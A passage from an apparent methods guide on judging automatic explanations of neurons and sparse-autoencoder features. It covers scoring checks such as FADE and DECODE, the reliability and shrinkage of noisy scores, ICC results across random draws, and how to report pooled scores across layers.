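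EleutherAI's *intervention scoring* tests an explanation against a feature's effect on the model's output. It raises the feature's activation while the model writes, and a scorer then reads the text produced with and without the change. The explanation gets a high score if it is much more plausible given the changed text than the unchanged text. EleutherAI found that this method could explain features that input-based scores had missed, such as one that promotes words about reputation.

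Because the researcher sets the activation, this approach can provide any number of trials, even for a neuron with no recorded firings. But it may put the network in a state that never arises by itself. Forcing a neuron that peaks at 0.05 up to 5 shows what its output weights can do, but almost nothing about what the neuron does in normal use. Researchers should keep forced values within the recorded range and report results from any larger values separately. Neither method can show that an explanation is wrong if it is only meant to describe inputs.

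### A bad explanation or a neuron without a short one

Each of these checks can fail for more than one reason, so Puri and colleagues' *FADE* combines four of them to narrow the reasons down. *Clarity* measures whether text written to fit the explanation activates the feature more than other text does, and *responsiveness* measures the same for natural text. *Purity* measures whether strong activations come only from text that fits the explanation. *Faithfulness* measures whether amplifying the feature brings the explained concept into the output.

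The scores are more informative together than separately. Low clarity with high purity, as with "under someone's belt" explained as "belt", suggests that the explanation is worded too generally. High clarity with low purity means the explanation is right about part of what the feature does but leaves out the rest. If the feature scores well on the first three measures and badly on faithfulness, the explanation may describe the inputs well but be a poor guide to outputs.

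Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the diagnosis to people, with software to help them. Three explainers each describe a feature, three scoring methods judge the descriptions, and an expert looks at where they agree. The expert first compares similar features in pairs, then judges whether the explanations are adequate, and only then looks for the source of any failure. Every feature ends up in one of five categories:

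| Category | What the expert finds | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations state the pattern in the examples | None |
| Missed syntax | The examples share a word part or ending that the explanations omit | Explainer |
| Missed context | The examples share a topic, field or tone that the explanations omit | Explainer |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Autoencoder |
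| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | Autoencoder |

A better prompt may fix the two explainer failures. The autoencoder failures require retraining the autoencoder or leaving the feature out. Incoherent splitting is the hardest failure to notice, because each half looks like a clean feature by itself. For example, two features might each fire on an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. Both could score well on detection but have low sensitivity.

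Three experts tried the system on 16,384 features. They labelled some, and a classifier learned from those labels and suggested categories for the rest. The approach uses agreement between explainers as a substitute for ground truth, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases. The problem is worse for a neuron that fires rarely, since three explainers that read the same six passages will probably agree whether or not the passages are typical. The label "noisy activation" also means only that a person saw no pattern, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

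Generated text can support this diagnosis. One batch of texts comes from the explanation and another from the activating examples, with a different model, or at least a fresh prompt, for each:

| Texts written from the explanation | Texts written from the examples | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fire | Mostly fire | The explanation is precise; recall is still unknown |
| Mostly silent | Mostly fire | There is a pattern, and the explanation misstates it |
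| Mostly silent | Mostly silent | The writer can't see the pattern, or the neuron responds to only part of it |
| Mostly fire | Mostly silent | The examples misled the writer; repeat with different ones |

The second row seems common. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the examples in the writer's prompt, and the resulting texts activated the features less often. From the samples they read, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general. The third row comes closest to evidence that a neuron has no short explanation, but a neuron that needs long context will produce the same result if the texts are short. Running the model on the original examples, cut to the length of the new texts, is a useful check before drawing that conclusion.

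### An order of checks for one doubtful neuron

The checks differ greatly in cost, and an early result often makes the later ones unnecessary. For one neuron with a doubtful score, a reasonable order is:

1. **Count the firings** and the documents they come from, and note the peak activation. If there are no firings, run the model on more text. If there are still none, stop and record that there is no evidence.
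2. **Test the scorer** with explanations borrowed from similar neurons. If they score as well as the real one, replace the scorer or the test passages, because the score says nothing about this neuron.
3. **Read the firings.** Fifty passages take a few minutes. If they share an obvious pattern that the explanation omits, rewrite the explanation and save some firings for testing it.
4. **Write about 20 texts from the explanation and 20 from the examples**, and compare the results with the table above. If 13 of 20 fire, the interval for precision runs from 0.41 to 0.85, so a borderline result calls for more texts.
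5. **Look for missed firings** in ordinary text. Read each one that the explanation doesn't cover, and decide whether a short clause would cover it. If the neuron has too few firings to support a figure for recall, leave the figure out.
6. **Have someone else judge the disputed inputs** without seeing the activations. This matters most when the texts from step 4 stayed silent, because the verdict then depends on whether they really resembled the examples.
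7. **Intervene only if the explanation has to support a claim about the output**, such as a plan to switch the neuron off. Use the passages where the neuron fires, and keep the activation within its usual range.

If the explanation fails at step 4 or 5, it is worth returning to step 3 once or twice with a different explainer. If those attempts also fail, "no adequate explanation found" is an accurate entry, with the number of attempts beside it. "Uninterpretable" would be too strong, because none of these checks can establish that no adequate explanation exists.

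## What can be concluded from scores pooled over many neurons

The checks for a single doubtful neuron take too long to repeat for every neuron in a layer, so researchers who study whole layers or models pool the automatic scores. They report the mean score, the share of neurons that score above a threshold, or a list of the best-explained neurons. They also search or group the explanations. Random error affects these results very differently.

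### A layer with known true scores

A neuron's true score is the average it would get if the test were repeated endlessly with new passages. Suppose the true scores in a layer follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

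| | Measured scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share above 0.6 | 3.7% | 0.003% |
| Share above 0.1 | 67% | 84% |
| Average of the 1% of neurons with the highest measured scores | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The mean score is accurate even though the extreme scores are badly wrong. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, about 370 would appear to score above 0.6, though probably none really would.

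The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between neurons:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.04} = 0.2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. If a neuron's measured score is $x$ and the layer's mean is $\mu$, the best estimate of its true score is $\mu + R(x - \mu)$. For a measured score of 0.7, this gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. Statisticians call this a shrunken estimate because it is closer to the mean than the measured score is.

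### Mean scores

Averaging removes errors that differ at random from neuron to neuron, but not errors that all the neurons share. With 1,000 neurons, the mean in the example has a standard error of only 0.007. But if a lenient scorer adds 0.1 to every score, the mean is 0.3 instead of 0.2, whether it covers ten neurons or 300,000. Test passages whose layout gives away the answer inflate the mean in the same way.

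Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much SAEBench's detection score varies with the random seed. Five runs with different seeds on one Gemma SAE averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two SAEs are each scored once, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 before seed variation becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben and colleagues, contains a clear example of a shared error. They explained and scored SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B five times, each time with a random draw of ten from a feature's 100 most activating passages. The table gives the mean over all features in each draw. Purity, a measure from *FADE*, tests whether strong activations come only from text that fits the explanation.

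| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

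The mean detection and fuzzing scores hardly change between draws. The simulation means swing by about 0.6, although each has a standard error of less than 0.03. They rise and fall together in the two models, which have different SAEs and different features, so something common to every feature in a draw must have changed. One possible cause is a random seed that picks the same ten ranks out of 100 for every feature. If so, giving each feature its own seed would turn the shared shift into independent noise, which averaging removes.

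van der Ben and colleagues describe the means as stable across most conditions. That holds when they change the text collection, where the simulation mean on Pythia stays between 0.57 and 0.71, but not for these draws. The upper figure, 0.71, comes from using each feature's ten strongest passages in the Pile. Replacing them with ten random ones from the top 100 lowered the mean to about 0.19 over the five draws.

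### The share of neurons above a threshold

OpenAI's count of neurons scoring at least 0.8 is a claim of this kind. Noise in the scores raises such a count when the threshold is far above the mean score and lowers it when the threshold is below the mean. Scoring more neurons makes the estimated share more precise but does not remove this bias.

Scoring each neuron several times and averaging does help. If one draw has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ independent draws has reliability $kR / (1 + (k-1)R)$. In the example layer this gives:

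| Draws averaged for each neuron | Reliability | Measured share above 0.6 | Expected true score when the average is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.7% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.14% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.013% | 0.62 |

Even after 20 draws, the measured share is about four times the true share. To estimate the true share, we first need the variance of the true scores, $\sigma_\theta^2$. The covariance between scores from two independent draws estimates this variance, because the errors in one draw are uncorrelated with those in the other.

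The last step assumes that true scores follow a bell curve, which may be wrong. A layer could contain a few neurons with excellent explanations and many with poor ones. Suppose 1% of the neurons have a true score of 0.7 and the rest follow the original curve. The expected true score of a neuron measured at 0.7 is then 0.35 instead of 0.30, since ordinary neurons that measured 0.7 by chance still outnumber the excellent ones. The estimated share of neurons with true scores above 0.6 would change far more, from almost nothing to about 1%.

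Changing the scorer can also move neurons across the threshold. In *From Input to Output* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol rejudged explanations for 250 Gemma features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for one score and 80.4% for another. If all the disagreements went the same way, the share of features that pass would change by about 13 percentage points for the first score and 20 for the second. If they went both ways, their effects on the share would partly cancel, but each disagreement would still change which features pass.

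A high correlation between scorers doesn't settle this, because a constant gap between their scores doesn't affect the correlation. *C²R* (2026), which compares methods of training SAEs, reports correlations above 0.81 between scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for every method. Three people also repeated the test on 30 features. GPT-5-mini gave the same answers as the people 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. When nearly all answers agree, the few that differ can account for much of the variation in scores between features.

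### Lists of the best-explained neurons

Choosing the neurons with the highest measured scores also selects for neurons whose measurement errors happened to be positive. In the example layer, the 1% of neurons with the highest measured scores have an average true score of 0.32, while the 1% with the highest true scores average 0.47.

Neurons that rarely fire make this worse because their scores are based on few test firings and so have large errors. Suppose 10% of a layer's neurons fire rarely, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the other neurons. Both groups have the same true scores as before. About 10% of the rare neurons then have measured scores above 0.6, compared with 0.23% of the others, so rare neurons make up 83% of the list. For a measured score of 0.7, the shrunken estimate of the true score is 0.25 for a rare neuron and 0.45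 for a frequent one.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from repeated scores of the same features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

The between-feature variance measures how much features differ in their long-run average scores, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes between repetitions. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and an ICC of 0.75 or higher is good. An ICC depends on the features as well as on the test. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC would be 0.2 for features whose true scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.8 for features whose true scores had a standard deviation of 0.4.

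Besides the draws, they varied three other parts of the procedure: the text collection (the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
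| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation barely changes its simulation or detection score, but every score becomes unreliable when new passages are drawn from the same collection. A low ICC across text collections could reflect differences between the collections rather than a flaw in the scores, since a feature may have a clear pattern in code and none in Wikipedia. But such differences can't fully explain the instability, because it also appeared between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

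The rankings were just as unstable. For simulation, the lists of the ten best features from two draws shared an average of about 0.3 features on Pythia and 0.6 on Apertus, no more than two random lists would. For fuzzing, they shared two or three. For detection, about nine of the ten best features stayed the same after a change of wording.

An ICC estimate can be negative even though a variance can't. The negative estimates here probably result from the shared shift between draws, which the version of the ICC used for the draws counts as within-feature variance. Based on the published means and standard deviations, removing that shift would raise the simulation figures to roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which are still very poor.

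A new draw can change the score even when the explanation stays much the same. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations were about algebraic equations, and three were identical in the parts the paper quotes, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Checking that an explainer keeps writing similar explanations therefore does not replace repeating the scoring.

Another reason for detection's low ICC is that its test is too short to rank features with such similar scores. Within a draw, the features' detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and with ten active and ten silent passages, a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05.

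### A stability check and its limits

van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting any differences in scores. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the top lists from different draws overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. They also ask researchers to name the text collection and the explainer, and to report how they chose passages, how many draws they made and at least one measure of stability.

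The ICC condition is reasonable, but the overlap condition is too easy to meet. With 250 features and lists of ten, two lists that overlap at twice the chance level share about 0.8 features. Nine of the ten features on a list might therefore be different next time, which matters to someone who plans to study them.

The study used one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer per model, with 100 to 267 features in each condition. For simulation, the scorer was prompted for one number per passage, although the paper describes the score as a prediction for each token. A correlation over a handful of passages will be noisy, so simulation over hundreds of tokens may be more reliable than these results suggest. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases it scored, which may have made their scores look more stable.

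Reliable scores can also be invalid. A test whose layout gives away the answers could produce the same scores every time without measuring the quality of the explanations.

### Searching and grouping explanations

Searching explanation texts is a good way to find candidate neurons, but the number of hits is not a reliable count of the relevant ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 neurons respond to deception, and the explainer mentions deception for 60 of them and for 0.2% of the others. A search then returns about 260 neurons, of which 60 are relevant, and misses the other 40 relevant neurons.

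Reading the passages behind a few dozen hits would show how many are wrong. Finding the misses is much harder, since there is only one for every 2,500 features that the search didn't return. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no feature for a concept, especially a rare one. The feature may never have fired on the recorded text.

Search results also depend on the text collection used to generate the explanations. For one Apertus feature, the explainer in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* described headings and titles when given passages from the Pile, physical properties with C4, the attribution of statements with Wikipedia, and assembly language with GitHub code. All four explanations had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82, so filtering out low scores would not have revealed the problem. A search for assembly language would find this feature only if the explanations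 were generated from code.

To group explanations, researchers usually start by converting each one into a vector and measuring how similar the vectors are. In the same study, paraphrases had an average similarity of about 0.95, and explanations of one feature from different text collections averaged about 0.83. But explanations of another Apertus feature still averaged 0.81, even though they described things as different as passive constructions and assembly language. A similarity of 0.8 may therefore be very weak evidence that two explanations agree. Anyone who groups explanations should first measure the similarity between explanations of randomly paired features and set the threshold well above it.

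Groups of explanations are also only a rough guide to groups of features. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the similarity of two features' explanations and the similarity of the directions they add to the model's activity. In one Pythia SAE, they examined a feature that fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, and a grouping based on explanations might separate them, but amplifying either changed the model's output in nearly the same way.

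An explainer's default answers can also create groups. If it gives "formal or technical writing" whenever it finds no clearer pattern, that group will look large in any layer with many hard-to-explain features.

### Neurons left out of the pool

These results usually cover only neurons active enough to score. On Apertus, requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of the features that had at least one. Suppose the remaining 49% average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean over the whole group could then be anywhere from 0.29 (0.49 × 0.6), if all the excluded features would have scored 0, to 0.80 (0.29 + 0.51), if they would all have scored 1.

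If a share $s$ of the neurons remains and their mean is $m$, the mean over all of them lies between $sm$ and $sm + 1 - s$. The same bounds apply to the share above a threshold. If 40% of the remaining features pass the threshold, between 20% and 71% of all features would.

The bounds also depend on which features are counted. The researchers found those Apertus features by sampling 2,000, most of which never reached the required activation. The 130 features with ten examples are only 6.5% of that sample, and if all 2,000 are counted, the bounds on the mean become 0.04 and 0.97.

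These bounds are wide because they allow for any values of the missing scores. To narrow them, one can pick 30 of the excluded neurons at random and score only those, by running the model on much more text. If the 30 average 0.3, the estimate for the whole Apertus group is 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.51 × 0.3, or about 0.45. Assuming that the excluded neurons resemble the others would be much riskier, since they were excluded for their low activity.

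### Comparing layers, models and autoencoders

Raw means can mislead even when nobody excludes any neurons. Suppose frequent neurons tend to get higher simulation scores than rare ones, and two layers have different proportions of each:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent neurons | 80% of the layer, mean 0.40 | 30% of the layer, mean 0.45 |
| Rare neurons | 20% of the layer, mean 0.10 | 70% of the layer, mean 0.15 |
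| Mean over the layer | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Layer B has better scores than the other layer for both frequent and rare neurons, but a lower mean over all neurons. When the two groups are given equal weight in each layer, B's mean is 0.30 and the other layer's is 0.25.

Other measures can give the layer with more rare neurons a higher mean score even if its explanations are just as faulty as the other layer's. Zhang and Wang point out that a test set drawn at random may contain no passage on which a rare feature fires. Even a wrong explanation then gets perfect accuracy if it fits none of the passages. Balanced accuracy has a milder form of this fault, because it penalises an overbroad explanation less when the neuron fires more rarely.

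An ordinary mean also gives every feature the same weight, however much it contributes. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing features typically supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input, though each SAE has thousands of features. They also tested explanations by having a model use them to rank three passages by activation, where guessing gets the order right 17% of the time. Explanations averaged 61.8% for the quarter of features that contribute most to the activation and 64.1% for the other features. The gap is small and varies by type of SAE, but it remained when they matched features by firing frequency. An unweighted mean can therefore slightly overstate how well the explanations cover the model's activity.

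Differences between SAE designs are often smaller than the effects of the scoring procedure. van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs on each model. On Pythia, the largest gap in mean simulation score was between 0.60 and 0.76, while the mean for a single SAE had moved by 0.65 between draws. Random draws accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores on both models, text collections for nearly 40% and SAE design for 2% to 3%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 59% for draws on Pythia, where the appendix has 50%.)

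The main result is that choices in the procedure outweigh SAE design, but this sets the combined variance from four sources against the variance from design alone. For detection on Apertus, design accounted for 15% of the variance, close to the 17% for draws and above the 9% for the explainer. The researchers call the estimates approximate because no experiment varied everything at once.

Small differences between similar SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Their detection scores varied mostly with the training run and the moment of measurement, not with the variant. Low reseeding noise in detection scores therefore isn't enough to show which variant is better. Chanin also could not check detection against known features, because those features are synthetic and have no meaning that words could describe.

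### Whether higher scores go with more useful features

People often use pooled scores to choose an SAE for a practical purpose. Wang and colleagues tested this use of them for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's output towards a concept. For each of their 90 SAEs, they compared the mean detection score with a steering score, in which a language model rates how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

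The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' detection and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with the higher detection score also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of this correlation may come from differences in how many features are active at once. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the correlation averaged 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative for the densest.

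Wang and colleagues then selected the features that changed the model's next-token probabilities most when amplified. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33, though they kept the best-performing subset for each SAE, so part of the gain may be due to selection. The gain had almost no correlation with the detection score (−0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that interpretability and utility diverge for the most effective features. Their evidence does not fully support this, because a percentage gain depends on each SAE's starting score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve.

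The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a high score steers better than another feature in the same SAE. It also doesn't cover other uses, such as searching for features or monitoring a model. For steering, testing candidate features directly is better than relying on their explanation scores.

### Reporting pooled scores

A report on pooled scores should begin with a random sample of all the neurons in the layer, including those that turn out to be silent. It is best to set the firing-rate bands and the minimum number of firings before looking at any scores. For an invented sample of 1,000 neurons, the main results could look like this:

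| Firing rate | Sampled | Scored | Mean score | Reliability of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 396 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 350 | 240 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Below 1 in 100,000, or never | 250 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The mean over the 666 scored neurons is 0.28. The other 334 could each score anywhere from 0 to 1, so the mean over all 1,000 lies between 0.19 and 0.52. The rarest band has the highest mean, but only 30 of its 250 neurons were scored, so this does not show that rare neurons have the best explanations. A comparison with another layer should use the same bands, text and minimum number of firings, and give each band the same weight in both layers.

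Five draws for each of 100 neurons per band, or for every neuron in a band with fewer than 100, are enough for a rough estimate of reliability. Each neuron should have its own random seed, and the report should give the mean of each draw separately, so that a shift like the one in the simulation scores is visible. The result measures the reliability of the scoring if the explanation stays fixed between draws, and of the whole procedure if the explainer writes a new one each time.

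For estimating a mean, the remaining budget is better used to score many neurons once each than to score fewer neurons repeatedly. In the example layer, scoring 5,000 neurons once gives a standard error of 0.003, compared with 0.004 for scoring 1,000 neurons five times. Repeated scores are more useful for ranking neurons or estimating the share that score above a threshold.

Any list of individual neurons should show shrunken estimates, calculated with the mean and reliability of each neuron's own band. In the invented sample, a single score of 0.7 becomes 0.51 in the most active band, 0.32 in the middle band and 0.37 in the rarest. The rarest band's estimate is higher than the middle band's only because it relies on a doubtful mean, which is a good reason to leave those neurons off the list until more text is available.

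Neurons selected for their high scores need to be scored again on passages not used to write, choose or score the explanations. In the example layer, the top 1% would average about 0.32 on new passages instead of 0.80. How far the average drops depends on how the true scores are distributed, but the new scores are always free of the luck that got these neurons selected. The new score is the one to publish, and a neuron that scores badly should stay in the list with its new score, because dropping it would select for luck a second time.
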